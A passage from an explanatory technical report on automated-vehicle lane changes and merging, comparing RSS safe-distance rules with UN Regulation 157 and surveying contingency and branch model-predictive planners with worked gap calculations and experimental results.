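To apply this last rule, RSS assumes that an offending vehicle will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision without breaking the limits on how the car behaves towards other road users. A car may not keep steering towards a van alongside once the sideways distance is unsafe, so RSS rules out the kind of evasive steering that led to Avride's recall. But RSS requires such a manoeuvre only when one exists, so a car can follow RSS and still have no safe way to avoid a collision.

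### Why cars that follow the rules do not collide

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road gives the proper response, no two cars will collide. The proof starts with any two cars in a safe situation. Before they can collide, they must become too close both lengthwise and sideways. When that happens, each gives the proper response, and they still have enough room to avoid a collision. The cars are then safe again or no longer approaching each other, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

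The proof deals with one pair of cars at a time, so it also has to show that a car's duties to several neighbours never conflict. Along the road, each neighbour can only lower the limit on how much the car may accelerate, so the car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest limit. If RSS required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. Stanford's controller could face this kind of conflict between another car and a wall.

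*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems such as moving vehicles, and proves that RSS prevents collisions along the road. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

The rules for merging are less settled. When two routes meet, a car's duties to vehicles on each can conflict, for example if one requires it to follow the first route and the other requires it to stay in the centre of the second. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *eRSS-RAMP* that the original RSS paper does not explain in detail how to adjust the safe distances for a motorway merge.

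### Lane changes under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. The original regulation limited the systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

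The car may make an ordinary lane change only if it has a reason to, such as a slower vehicle ahead or a lane it can no longer use. It needs working sensors covering the front, sides and rear. The next lane must have enough space, or the car must predict that it will shortly, and the car must also predict that the space will stay free throughout the manoeuvre. Finally, it must predict that it will finish the manoeuvre before traffic brings it to a standstill.

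The automated car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake. If traffic makes braking necessary, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to keep a gap of at least the distance the automated car travels in one second. More specific national traffic rules take precedence.

The calculation assumes that the driver behind starts braking 0.4 s after the automated car's front wheel crosses the lane marking. This applies only if the car has already been moving towards the marking for at least 1 s, with the approaching vehicle in full view of its sensors. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 s. If the automated car holds its speed, the gap it needs when its wheel reaches the marking is

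d = (v_r − v_f)B + (v_r − v_f)²/(2A) + v_f C

where *A* is 3 m/s², *B* is the delay and *C* is one second. With the vehicle behind at 30 m/s and the merging car at 25 m/s, this gives 2 m + 4 m + 25 m, or about 31 m. With the longer delay, it gives about 36 m.

If the vehicle behind is travelling at the same speed or slower, the gap must be at least the distance that vehicle covers in one second. In the Munich example, both vehicles were travelling at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap, which would just satisfy the regulation. RSS would require about 57 m with the values used above.

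If the car's sensors detect nothing behind it, the car must also assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range at 160 km/h or 30 km/h above the speed limit, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car changing lanes at 25 m/s would need to see about 96 m behind it. The regulation is more cautious here than the Munich planner's prediction, which assumed that everyone obeyed the speed limit.

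GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of changes to the regulation, summarises four supplements to the 2023 version, adopted up to June 2025. None of the summaries mentions a change to the braking limits. The fourth supplement restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

### Why one rule needs 120 m and the other 31 m

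Almost all of the difference comes from what the rules assume about the merging car. RSS allows for the possibility that it brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill as soon as it has merged. The calculation under Regulation 157 assumes it continues at 25 m/s, so the driver behind only has to slow by 5 m/s.

Under RSS, the driver behind might accelerate for a second before braking, which is a more pessimistic assumption than the regulation's. But if the merging car held its speed, that driver would close the gap by only about 12 m, well within the regulation's 31 m.

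If the merging car had to stop suddenly, a gap of 31 m would not be enough. Avoiding a collision would take about 47 m, even if the driver behind responded after 1 s and also braked at 8 m/s². The regulation reduces this risk by limiting the automated car's braking. If the car slows down during the lane change, it must include this in the calculation and brake no harder than 2 m/s². If the driver behind still has too little room at the end of the lane change, the car must not brake any harder for at least two seconds.

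Both limits have exceptions for avoiding a collision, so the remaining danger is that traffic ahead stops just after the car has merged. RSS protects the driver behind in this case, but it requires a gap almost four times as long as the regulation's. A planner using the shorter gap would need to check the road ahead especially carefully before merging.

The regulation also covers the opposite situation, in which another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. Here it sets a much stricter standard for the automated car than for a human driver. The car must avoid a collision if braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35 s delay would prevent it, provided the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s.

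| Rule, with the rear vehicle at 30 m/s and the front one at 25 m/s | Gap |
|---|---|
| RSS with the values above | 120 m |
| Regulation 157, ordinary lane change with a 1.4 s delay | 36 m |
| Regulation 157, ordinary lane change with a 0.4 s delay | 31 m |
| Regulation 157, gap beyond which an automated rear car must avoid a vehicle cutting in | 4 m |

A gap of 31 m therefore leaves a lot of room for an alert driver, as long as the car in front keeps moving.

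### If the lane change cannot be completed

Regulation 157 allows a car to abandon a lane change it has begun. The car must then steer back into its original lane if traffic permits, and must end up in a single lane. If traffic stops it between two lanes, it should complete the change or return at the next opportunity.

These rules do not require the car to make sure that its original lane will stay free, so a contingency planner would also have to check that the car can return to it.

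If a collision is imminent, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, which can mean braking as hard as possible or swerving. It may swerve into another lane only if that is at least as safe as braking and does not cause another collision. It also must not force a driver in that lane to brake harder than they can manage.

### The duty to stop safely

Regulation 157 also requires a fallback for when the person in the driver's seat does not respond to a request to take over. The car must then perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre can begin no sooner than 10 s after the request, unless there is a severe fault. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

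The car must request a takeover early enough to stop before any planned event it cannot handle, such as the exit it has to take. At a steady 25 m/s, it travels 250 m in the 10 s allowed for the human to take over and another 78 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it must make the request at least 328 m before the exit. This is a point of no return like the one calculated for the slip road, but with the 10 s added.

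The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach such a place. For these lane changes, the car may expect others to brake slightly harder, at up to 3.7 m/s². When it moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, it also needs to leave only half a second's distance. With enough warning to the driver behind, this reduces the 31 m gap to about 16 m.

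The regulation allows the car to demand harder braking from other drivers here because it might otherwise have to stop in a lane with moving traffic. The stopped car would be in a viable state only if every driver approaching from behind noticed it in time.

### What the newer UN regulation changes

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

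A meeting report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the new regulation as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

The duty to reach a safe stop also becomes less specific. According to a proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation sets out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how. The car might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

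Neither document mentions a limit on how hard a lane change may force another vehicle to brake. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose its own limit and defend it in the safety case. It could use the 3 m/s² from Regulation 157, which remains in use for lane keeping systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were still amending that regulation in September 2026.

### Which numbers to use

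Critics of RSS object that its proof depends on numbers that are hard to justify. The table shows how much the 120 m gap changes when one assumption changes. The first four changes concern drivers' behaviour and the last two concern the road.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance under RSS |
|---|---|
| None | 120 m |
| Driver behind does not accelerate before braking | 103 m |
| Driver behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 77 m |
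| Driver behind takes 2 s to respond instead of 1 s | 169 m |
| Merging car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 107 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 209 m |
| 6% downhill slope, with the same force on the brakes | 139 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept a trade-off in how hard the rear car assumes the front car could brake. If it assumes unlimited braking, it has to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. If it assumes too little, the proof fails whenever the front car brakes harder than assumed. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what drivers may expect of one another.

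Regulators would still need evidence. Lin and colleagues describe several studies that chose values using recordings of motorway traffic. They also mention IEEE Standard 2846 as part of the effort to standardise RSS. That standard lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, but does not set their values.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, use driving data to learn how people share responsibility for avoiding each other. They build the result into a control barrier function, a safety filter that restricts a car more as it nears the edge of the safe set. The share expected of each driver depends on the situation, so the car does not always have to assume the worst. But drivers in ordinary traffic often follow too closely, and a car that learns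 from them could come to treat this as reasonable.

Friction and slope are also difficult because they change from one stretch of road to the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Engineers could also set different values for slopes, but the car would have to determine the gradient and the grip available to the vehicle behind, whose tyres may be worse than the car's.

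Regulation 157 uses a braking rate of 3 m/s² whatever the road surface, although it also requires the car to adapt its speed to the conditions. Using a fixed rate adds little risk when the difference in speed is small. For example, if ice limited the driver behind to 1 m/s², the 31 m gap would shrink to about 17 m before the speeds matched. If the driver behind were doing 40 m/s and the merging car 25 m/s, the regulation's gap would be about 69 m, but a driver who could brake at only 1 m/s² would need about 119 m just to avoid a collision.

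### Merging when there is no large enough gap

In dense traffic, these distances are too long for a car to merge under either rule unless someone makes room. If 2,000 vehicles an hour pass in one lane at 25 m/s, there is one every 45 m, with about 40 m between them. With the values used above, RSS requires 78 m behind the merging car alone. Regulation 157 requires 25 m, but leaving that much behind a 5 m car puts it only 10 m from the vehicle ahead, a distance it covers in 0.4 s.

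Shetty and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case, as RSS does, is impractical in such situations because it holds up too much traffic. Their example is a car turning left across a lane hidden by queuing vehicles. Even if oncoming drivers react in 0.7 s and brake at 4 m/s², the car can guarantee a safe turn only if they are travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) or less. Shetty and colleagues recommend connecting cars by radio to each other and to equipment at junctions, so they can share what they detect and coordinate who goes first.

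Supporters of RSS can reply that it already allows more than a strictly polite driver would attempt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a lane change may affect other cars' speed, because forbidding this would block traffic. The required distance also shrinks quickly as speed falls, to about 11 m when everyone is doing 5 m/s. That helps in a slow queue, but much less on a fast, full motorway.

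Lin and colleagues developed eRSS-RAMP to extend RSS to motorway merges. When a merging car crosses the lane marking, halfway through the lane change, it must be a safe distance ahead of the vehicle behind, even if that vehicle has been accelerating as hard as it can since the lane change began. After that, the driver behind must respond under the usual RSS rule.

If the lane change lasts 4 s, the speeds are the same as before and the other vehicle accelerates at up to 2 m/s², that vehicle could gain 14 m in the first half, so the car needs 14 m more than the safe distance when it decides to go. To join behind a vehicle instead, the car must still be a safe distance back when the lane change is complete. If there is never enough space, the rule explicitly requires the car to stop before its lane ends, as in the slip-road example, and then try again.

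The planner also uses the RSS distances to shape its path. It surrounds each other vehicle with a virtual field that pushes the car away, and makes the field larger where the safe distance is longer. It then fits an S-shaped path through the gap. If no path leaves enough room in front and behind, the planner cancels the lane change.

When the gap is too small, eRSS-RAMP can send connected cars a request to make room, and it has a backup plan in case they refuse or do not answer. In simulations, the planner shortened the distance needed to merge by 53% and the time by 73.5%. Lin and colleagues assumed that no radio messages were lost and that each arrived within about half a millisecond. The results therefore provide little evidence about merging in front of human drivers who receive no such messages. In that case, the car may still have to stop and wait.

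Open-source software already includes the basic distance checks. Lin and colleagues describe an open-source RSS library that its developers have linked to the Carla driving simulator and Baidu's Apollo driving software. Autoware, another open-source driving system, uses a similar check when it changes lanes.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding a crash

RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, but it doesn't rule out accidents that others cause. Suppose the car merges 120 m ahead of the vehicle doing 30 m/s and then has to brake at 8 m/s² to a standstill. If the driver behind takes 2.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s², the vehicle will hit the car at about 15 m/s (54 km/h). Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for the collision because they responded too late. But 2.5 s is within the range of human reaction times that Shetty and colleagues use, so this driver might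 not be unusually slow.

The limits RSS sets are partly a social judgement. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as a duty to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and notes that what counts as either depends on what a society accepts. NHTSA made a similar judgement when it wrote of Avride's "inappropriate assertiveness". A formula with agreed values would make such judgements more consistent and help investigators decide who was at fault.

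The Munich planner has the same limitation, because it prepares only for legal behaviour. RSS goes further in one respect by requiring a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another, and Regulation 157 has almost the same requirement. A car that has merged could meet it by speeding up or changing lanes when the driver behind fails to slow down. But if the car has stopped for a queue and the lanes beside it are full, it can do neither. A planner designed to protect its passengers as well as avoid blame would need to allow for drivers who are slow to react before it merged, and leave a larger gap when the traffic ahead looked likely to stop.

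## Planners that keep two continuations open until the other driver's intention shows

While the other driver's intention is unclear, a planner can prepare for both outcomes by computing a small tree of plans. The plans start with the same actions, then split into one branch in case the driver yields and another in case they don't.

The Munich planner also keeps a fallback for every manoeuvre, but it starts with a fixed nominal plan and then searches for a fallback to add to it. A tree planner plans the shared opening segment and both branches together, so the need for a fallback can change how the car drives from the start.

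### One opening for both outcomes

If a car has 120 m of slip road left and holds 20 m/s, after 3.2 s it can no longer stop before the end by braking at 4 m/s². That is too early if the neighbouring driver's intention shows only after 4 s.

At a constant 18.2 m/s from the start, the car keeps the option of stopping for the full 4 s. It then has 47 m left, just enough to stop from that speed. A car that enters the slip road at 20 m/s can keep the option for just as long by slowing at about 0.57 m/s² over those 4 s, which its passengers would barely notice.

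The opening must also leave the car able to merge if the neighbour yields. With 47 m left at 18.2 m/s, the car has 2.6 s to cross a 3.5 m lane, which takes a sideways acceleration of about 2.1 m/s². A slower opening leaves more road, but the car then has to regain more speed. After 4 s at 14 m/s, it would have 64 m left and need 51 m to get back to 20 m/s at 2 m/s².

### The optimisation problem

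Zheng and colleagues write the general problem as follows, with each branch *b* running from the present to the planning horizon:

minimise Σ_b w_b [ Σ_k c(x_k^b, u_k^b) + V(x_N^b) ]

subject, on every branch, to

1. x_{k+1}^b = f(x_k^b, u_k^b)
2. x_k^b ∈ X_safe^b
3. u_k^b = u_k^{b′} for every k < τ(b, b′)
4. x_N^b ∈ X_inv^b

Here *x* is the car's state at step *k*, *u* is its control at that step, and *N* is the last step. The weight *w* is usually the estimated probability of the branch. The cost *c* covers things like harsh braking and lost time, and *V* is a cost on the final state.

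The first condition requires the car's motion to satisfy its equations of motion. The second keeps the car clear of the other vehicle, given what that vehicle does on the branch. The fourth requires the branch to end in a set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

The third condition, non-anticipativity, requires the controls on branches *b* and *b*′ to be identical before step τ(*b*, *b*′), the first step at which the car can distinguish the branches from its observations. Without this condition, the planner would produce two unrelated plans, one speeding up immediately and the other braking immediately, and the car would have no basis for choosing between them.

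The branching time therefore controls how cautious the plan is. If the branches separate immediately, the plan treats the other driver's intention as already known. If they separate only beyond the horizon, a single sequence of controls has to suit both outcomes, so the car on the slip road stops every time.

### Why an unlikely branch still shapes the opening

The weights on the two branches affect the planner's objective function but not its safety conditions. Even a planner that gives the neighbour a 1% chance of not yielding must find a way to stop in that case, so the part of the plan that both branches share must slow the car enough to make the stop possible.

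A simplified version of the slip-road problem shows how the two interact. The car starts at 20 m/s and slows at a constant rate for 4 s. If the neighbour yields, the car returns to 20 m/s over the next 4 s. Otherwise, it stops at the end of the lane. The planner minimises the square of the acceleration, summed over time.

| Weight on the neighbour not yielding | Slowing chosen by cost alone | Braking then needed to stop | Slowing chosen with a 4 m/s² braking limit |
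|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |
| 5% | 0.26 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 0.57 m/s² |
| 1% | 0.06 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | 0.57 m/s² |

When the car may well have to stop, slowing early is worthwhile because it makes the stop gentler. Once the probability that the neighbour won't yield falls below about 13%, the braking limit alone determines the opening of the plan. The car then slows by the same small amount to keep its fallback whether the neighbour is 95% or 99% likely to yield.

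### Why each branch must end in a viable state

Like the 3 s plans described earlier, a branch can be collision-free up to the horizon and still leave the car unable to stop in time. Suppose a tree planner looks 5 s ahead and considers holding 20 m/s for 4 s, then braking if the neighbour has not yielded. That branch ends with the car at 17.2 m/s and 21 m of road left, but the car needs 37 m to stop.

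This plan fails the fourth condition. If the other driver does not yield, the branch must end with enough road left for the car to stop, and if the driver yields, it must end with the car in its new lane at a safe distance from the vehicles around it. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 planner by Geurts and colleagues that uses two separate sets of final states for a merge, one ahead of the other vehicle and one behind it. Geurts and colleagues proved that this planner is recursively feasible.

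If the other driver's intention is still unclear when the branches are due to separate, the planner can have both begin with a stop before the lane ends, which is safe whether or not the other driver yields. This may not work halfway through a merge. One branch might require the car to speed up to stay ahead of a driver closing in from behind, while the other requires it to brake for traffic ahead. No single first action then suits both branches, so the car needs to know the other driver's intention before it reaches that point.

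### An icy corner and an opening car door

The first tests of this idea on a full-size car dealt with uncertainty about ice rather than about other drivers. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes had a Volkswagen GTI turn left at 5 m/s on a snow-covered track that might have ice on it. Their controller computed two trajectories at once, one for snow and one for ice, and required both to begin with the same steering command.

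On the snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, a car at 5 m/s can follow a curve with a radius of about 10 m. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.10, it needs a radius of about 25 m. The controller therefore moved the car wide before the corner and turned in early to make the curve gentler, whether or not there was ice.

When there was ice, an ordinary controller that planned only for snow followed the centre of the lane, and the car slid across the road boundary and regained its grip only on the snow beyond. The contingency controller, which had also planned for ice, did far better but still let the car drift 20 cm over the edge of the road.

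Alsterda and colleagues give part of the reason. Their simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice could provide. The controller could also break its constraints at a heavy penalty, and it could only steer, although they acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest answer.

In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) then tested the method on X1, the Stanford car used in the lane-swapping experiment. X1 drove at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door might open 1 m into its lane at 2 m/s. With a weight of 25% on the door opening, X1 moved about 11 cm away from the parked car while the door was still shut. When the door began to open, X1 steered around it.

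They repeated the test with different weights. With the weight at 0%, X1 stayed on its line until the door moved, then swerved as fast as its steering model allowed. At 100%, it kept well away from the door from the start. X1 avoided the door in both cases, because the weight affected only how much it moved aside in advance.

A toy problem in the same paper gives this effect a formula. A point moves forward one unit per step towards a barrier ten steps away, which may rise to a height of 1. The point can move up by any amount at each step, and the cost is the sum of the squared movements. If *P* is the weight on the barrier rising and *N* is the number of steps, the best first movement is

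u₀ = P / (P + N − 1)

With *N* = 10, this is 0.1 when *P* is 100%, so the point climbs evenly over the ten steps. When *P* is 25%, it is only 0.027, so the point climbs slightly at first and does most of its climbing in the branch where the barrier rises.

Alsterda and Gerdes then simulated a barrier with a 10% chance of starting to rise at each step. A weight of about 25% gave the lowest average cost, although the barrier had a 65% chance of rising within ten steps. The best weight for comfort and efficiency is therefore not simply the event's probability, and they expect it to be hard to find for real systems.

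In both experiments, the two trajectories share only their first 20 ms command. The method assumes that the controller can detect by the next step whether the event has happened. This is reasonable for a door, at least if the car's sensors detect the movement immediately. In the test, the researchers gave X1 the door's position, size and speed in advance, and it used no cameras or lidar.

A driver's intention takes much longer to show. On the slip road, a controller with such a short opening that gave no weight to the neighbour refusing to yield would hold 20 m/s for 3.2 s and then brake at the full 4 m/s². It would still be able to stop, because each new plan must include a stop, but it would brake abruptly and have no margin for a wet road. A longer opening spreads the braking over the whole wait.

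### Branch model predictive control

*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) accounts for several decisions by the other driver within one plan. It models the driver with a short list of policies, such as holding speed, slowing down or changing lanes. The driver may switch policy every few steps, and the plan's tree of possible futures splits at each of these points. With two policies and two splits, the tree has seven segments and four possible endings.

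The planner weights each segment by the estimated probability that the driver will choose that policy. These weights can also depend on the automated car's actions, as in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023), where drivers react to the car's moves.

In Chen and colleagues' version of the problem, unlike the general one above, a plan may break a safety constraint. Doing so adds a penalty to the segment's cost, which the planner multiplies by the segment's weight. A penalty of 1,000 per metre for overrunning the lane counts as 500 if the chance of the neighbour not yielding is 50%, but only as 1 if the chance is 0.1%. The planner might then accept an overrun on the unlikely branch in exchange for a smoother opening. A large enough penalty would prevent this, but the less likely the branch, the larger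 the penalty has to be.

To protect against poor probability estimates, Chen and colleagues replace the average cost with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose the neighbour has a 10% chance of not yielding, that outcome has the higher cost, and α is 20%. The neighbour then does not yield in half of the worst 20% of outcomes, so the effective weight of that branch rises from 10% to 50%.

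CVaR multiplies the probability of a bad branch by up to 1/α, so setting α to 20% allows for a probability estimate that is up to five times too low. It cannot account for a behaviour that has an estimated probability of zero or is missing from the tree.

The researchers tested the planner in simulated overtaking and merging, and on a four-legged robot moving beside another. They report that it balanced safety and performance in a way that resembled human behaviour.

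### A learned planner compared with ones that do not wait

In *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), Rhinehart, He and colleagues trained a neural network to plan contingently without an explicit tree. The network predicts each vehicle's next position from the past positions of all the vehicles and a random number for each vehicle that represents its driver's choices.

To plan, the software selects the automated car's numbers and leaves the other driver's random. Since each predicted movement depends on what has already happened, the same numbers can make the car turn if the other driver slows and wait if the other driver does not. The plan can react at every step, so nobody has to choose when it should branch.

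Rhinehart and colleagues built three tasks in the CARLA driving simulator: turning left across an oncoming vehicle, overtaking on a highway, and turning right into an occupied lane. The other driver might or might not cooperate. The researchers ran each planner 30 times per task and counted how often the car reached its goal, and how often it did so without a near-collision and as quickly as an expert.

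| Planner | Reached the goal (of 90) | As quickly as an expert, with no near-collision (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 83 | 82 |
| One fixed path that must suit every outcome | 90 | 0 |
| Assumes the other driver will follow its plan | 82 | 30 |
| Ignores the other driver's future movements | 55 | 26 |

The planner with one fixed path always waited for the other vehicle to pass, even when the other driver would have yielded. The planner that assumed the other driver would yield was quick, but it had a near-collision whenever the driver refused. Google's Lexus failed in a similar way when its software relied on the bus yielding.

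The comparison isolates the value of planning to react, since the two middle planners in the table also considered the other vehicle. But it provides little evidence about safety on real roads, because Rhinehart and colleagues wrote the driving rules that generated the training data, including each way the other driver might respond, and tested the planners on the same tasks at new locations. Their planner maximises an average over possible outcomes and can add a large penalty for breaking a constraint, but it has no hard safety constraint on each outcome. It therefore has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' planner when a dangerous outcome is unlikely. It also failed to reach the goal in seven runs, while the most cautious planner never failed.

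### Updating the odds while driving

*RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the driver's intention at every step. Suppose the slip-road planner starts with a 50% estimate that the neighbour will yield. If the neighbour's next movement is three times as likely from a driver who will not yield as from one who will, the estimate falls to 25%. A second such observation lowers it to 10%.

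The planner generates many candidate openings and, for each one, many continuations for every intention. It discards candidates that are too risky and picks the opening with the lowest total cost, using the updated probabilities as weights. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the vehicles' masses and relative speed. The planner could therefore accept a higher chance of a minor collision than of a severe one.

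This risk limit is weaker than a safety constraint on every branch. For the opening of the plan, the planner multiplies the collision probability under each intention by the likelihood of that intention, then adds the results. An intention with a 2% probability can therefore add at most 2 percentage points to the total, even if it would make a collision certain. The formula can also give less weight to risks later in the plan, though these often indicate that the car has lost its last fallback.

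Mustafa and colleagues simulated a T-junction where two other vehicles might each do one of two things. The car planned 5 s ahead, and its plan branched at 2.4 s. They ran each planner 100 times.

| Planner | Mean distance travelled | Mean smallest gap | Mean hardest acceleration or braking | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency, with updated probabilities | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 2.9 m/s² | 0% |
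| Contingency, without updating | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0% |
| Single plan safe for every intention | 80.5 m | 2.22 m | 1.2 m/s² | 0% |
| Plans only for the likeliest intention | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 1.4 m/s² | 3.9% |

With contingency planning, the car travelled 13% further than with a single safe plan, but it came closer to other vehicles and braked harder because it delayed braking until it had more information. The planner that considered only the most likely intention travelled furthest but sometimes crashed.

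The contingency planner completed a simulated overtaking task in 3.3 s on average, compared with 4.7 s for Chen and colleagues' older method. The planner with a single safe plan never overtook. Mustafa and colleagues adapted the older method themselves, and it used a different type of optimiser, so the 1.4 s difference may not come entirely from how the two planners handle uncertainty.

### Choosing when to branch

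Planners need to compare two times. The first is when the car will be able to tell what the other driver is doing, which depends on the driver and the sensors. The second is the last moment at which the car can still choose either branch, which depends on its speed, its brakes and the road. A plan is sound only if the first time is no later than the second. On the slip road at 20 m/s, the car can't tell what the other driver is doing until 4 s, but it must choose a branch by 3.2 s. Slowing to 18.2 m/s lets it wait until 4 s to choose.

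Many methods estimate only the first deadline. According to Zheng and colleagues, some planners branch once the predicted movements for different intentions are statistically distinct. The planner MARC instead compares the car's own plans and branches when they diverge by more than a set distance. Both approaches need carefully chosen thresholds.

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) compute the second deadline in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, using reachable sets to find the longest time the car can postpone its decision and still carry out every branch. Zheng and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Elango and colleagues that makes the branching time part of the optimisation, so the planner can weigh the benefit of waiting for information against the drawbacks of delay. They suggest combining the two approaches, with reachable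 sets fixing a safe window and the optimisation setting the branching time within it.

Mustafa and colleagues tested branching times from 0.2 s to 5 s at the T-junction, with 100 runs for each. The highest risk in any run rose as the branching time got shorter. At 2.0 s or less, the planner sometimes could not find a trajectory within its risk limit and had to use the least risky one available.

They also gave the planner the true time when the intentions became clear, information no real car could have. The car travelled less than 0.4 m farther than with the fixed 2.4 s. But the fixed value was only slightly longer than the values that failed, and the right value will differ between junctions, speeds and drivers.

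The harm done by an early branching time also depends on what the planner does when that time comes. If a slip-road planner with a branching time of 2 s then drops the less likely branch, the car may hold 20 m/s until it no longer has room to stop. If the planner keeps both branches in every new tree until the neighbour has shown their intention, the requirement to be able to stop will slow the car in time. The second approach is safer because a wrong estimate of the branching time only makes the ride somewhat less comfortable.

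### When the probabilities are wrong

Mustafa and colleagues warn that the probabilities from prediction software are usually poor, and that relying on them alone could cause collisions. Updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule helps, but it can also make a planner too confident, because it treats each observation as new evidence even though successive measurements of one vehicle often repeat the same information.

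Suppose the neighbour lifts off the accelerator for a moment because of a bend ahead. Each measurement of this slight slowing is three times as likely from a driver who will yield as from one who won't. Starting from even odds, three measurements at 0.2 s intervals raise the estimated chance of yielding to 96% in 0.6 s. If the planner treats 95% as certain, it drops the other branch, and with it the fallback, because of a single brief movement.

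If every branch has a hard constraint, errors in the weights affect only comfort and efficiency, as in the car-door test. This protection lasts only while the branch remains in the tree, so engineers who use a confidence threshold to remove branches need much better evidence for that threshold than for the weights. On the slip road, the planner could also keep the branch in which the neighbour does not yield until the neighbour has opened a gap large enough to use.

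### Drivers who do something else

The guarantee covers only the behaviours in the tree, but how much this matters depends on the fallback. On the slip road, stopping before the lane ends works whether the neighbour holds speed, accelerates or brakes, as long as they stay in their lane. One branch ending in a stop therefore covers many behaviours missing from the tree.

Dropping back 20 m to join behind the neighbour, which takes about 6.4 s, is much more fragile. It works if the neighbour holds 20 m/s. If the neighbour instead brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to let the car in, it also falls back about 20 m in that time. The two vehicles end up side by side again, with no more than about 12 m of slip road left. A planner whose tree contained only "yields at once" and "holds speed" would have accepted this fallback, even though it fails when the neighbour yields a little late.

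A driver may also yield and then change their mind. The tree can include this if it splits a second time, as Chen and colleagues' tree does. Otherwise, the planner may let the car pass the last point where it could stop as soon as the other driver begins to slow, and have no fallback if that driver speeds up again.

*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* describes two driving policies trained to cross a simulated intersection. One learned to cross as quickly as possible without colliding. The other was penalised for driving like the first and learned to drive more slowly. When the researchers changed the mix of aggressive and cooperative drivers, the fast policy succeeded in only 49.6% of runs, and the slower one in up to 95.4%. The result suggests that a fallback which differs from the nominal plan can cope with drivers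 it was not trained for, although these policies do not use a tree.

Some researchers have recently tried to find missing events automatically. Zheng and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a 2025 system by Ganai and colleagues that uses large models trained on images and text to anticipate hazards such as road closures and generate fallbacks for them. Zheng and colleagues note that such methods generally lack formal proofs. A proof can show that a branch in the tree is safe, but not that the software has identified every branch it needs.

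### Keeping the tree small

The number of endings grows exponentially with the number of drivers and splits. If one driver has three options and the tree splits twice, there are nine endings. With three such drivers, each split has 27 combinations, so two splits give 729 endings. For this reason, Chen and colleagues considered only one other vehicle and left larger groups for later work.

Planning even two continuations takes longer than planning one. In the ice experiment, the ordinary controller needed 4.5 ms on average and the contingency controller 11 ms, with some cycles taking 16 ms. Mustafa and colleagues' planner took about 0.18 s, nearly as long as one of its 0.2 s planning steps, though they expect that parallel computing would shorten this.

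Removing unlikely branches to fix this also removes their safety constraints. On the slip road, deleting a branch with a 1% probability would let the car hold 20 m/s and lose the option of stopping.

Bouzidi and colleagues instead group predictions by the space each leaves for the automated car, which they call a driving corridor. They merge corridors that overlap, but every prediction still counts towards the safety constraints. For example, the slip-road car has the same fallback whether the neighbouring driver speeds up, holds speed or has not seen it, so a single branch that ends in a stop can cover all three cases.

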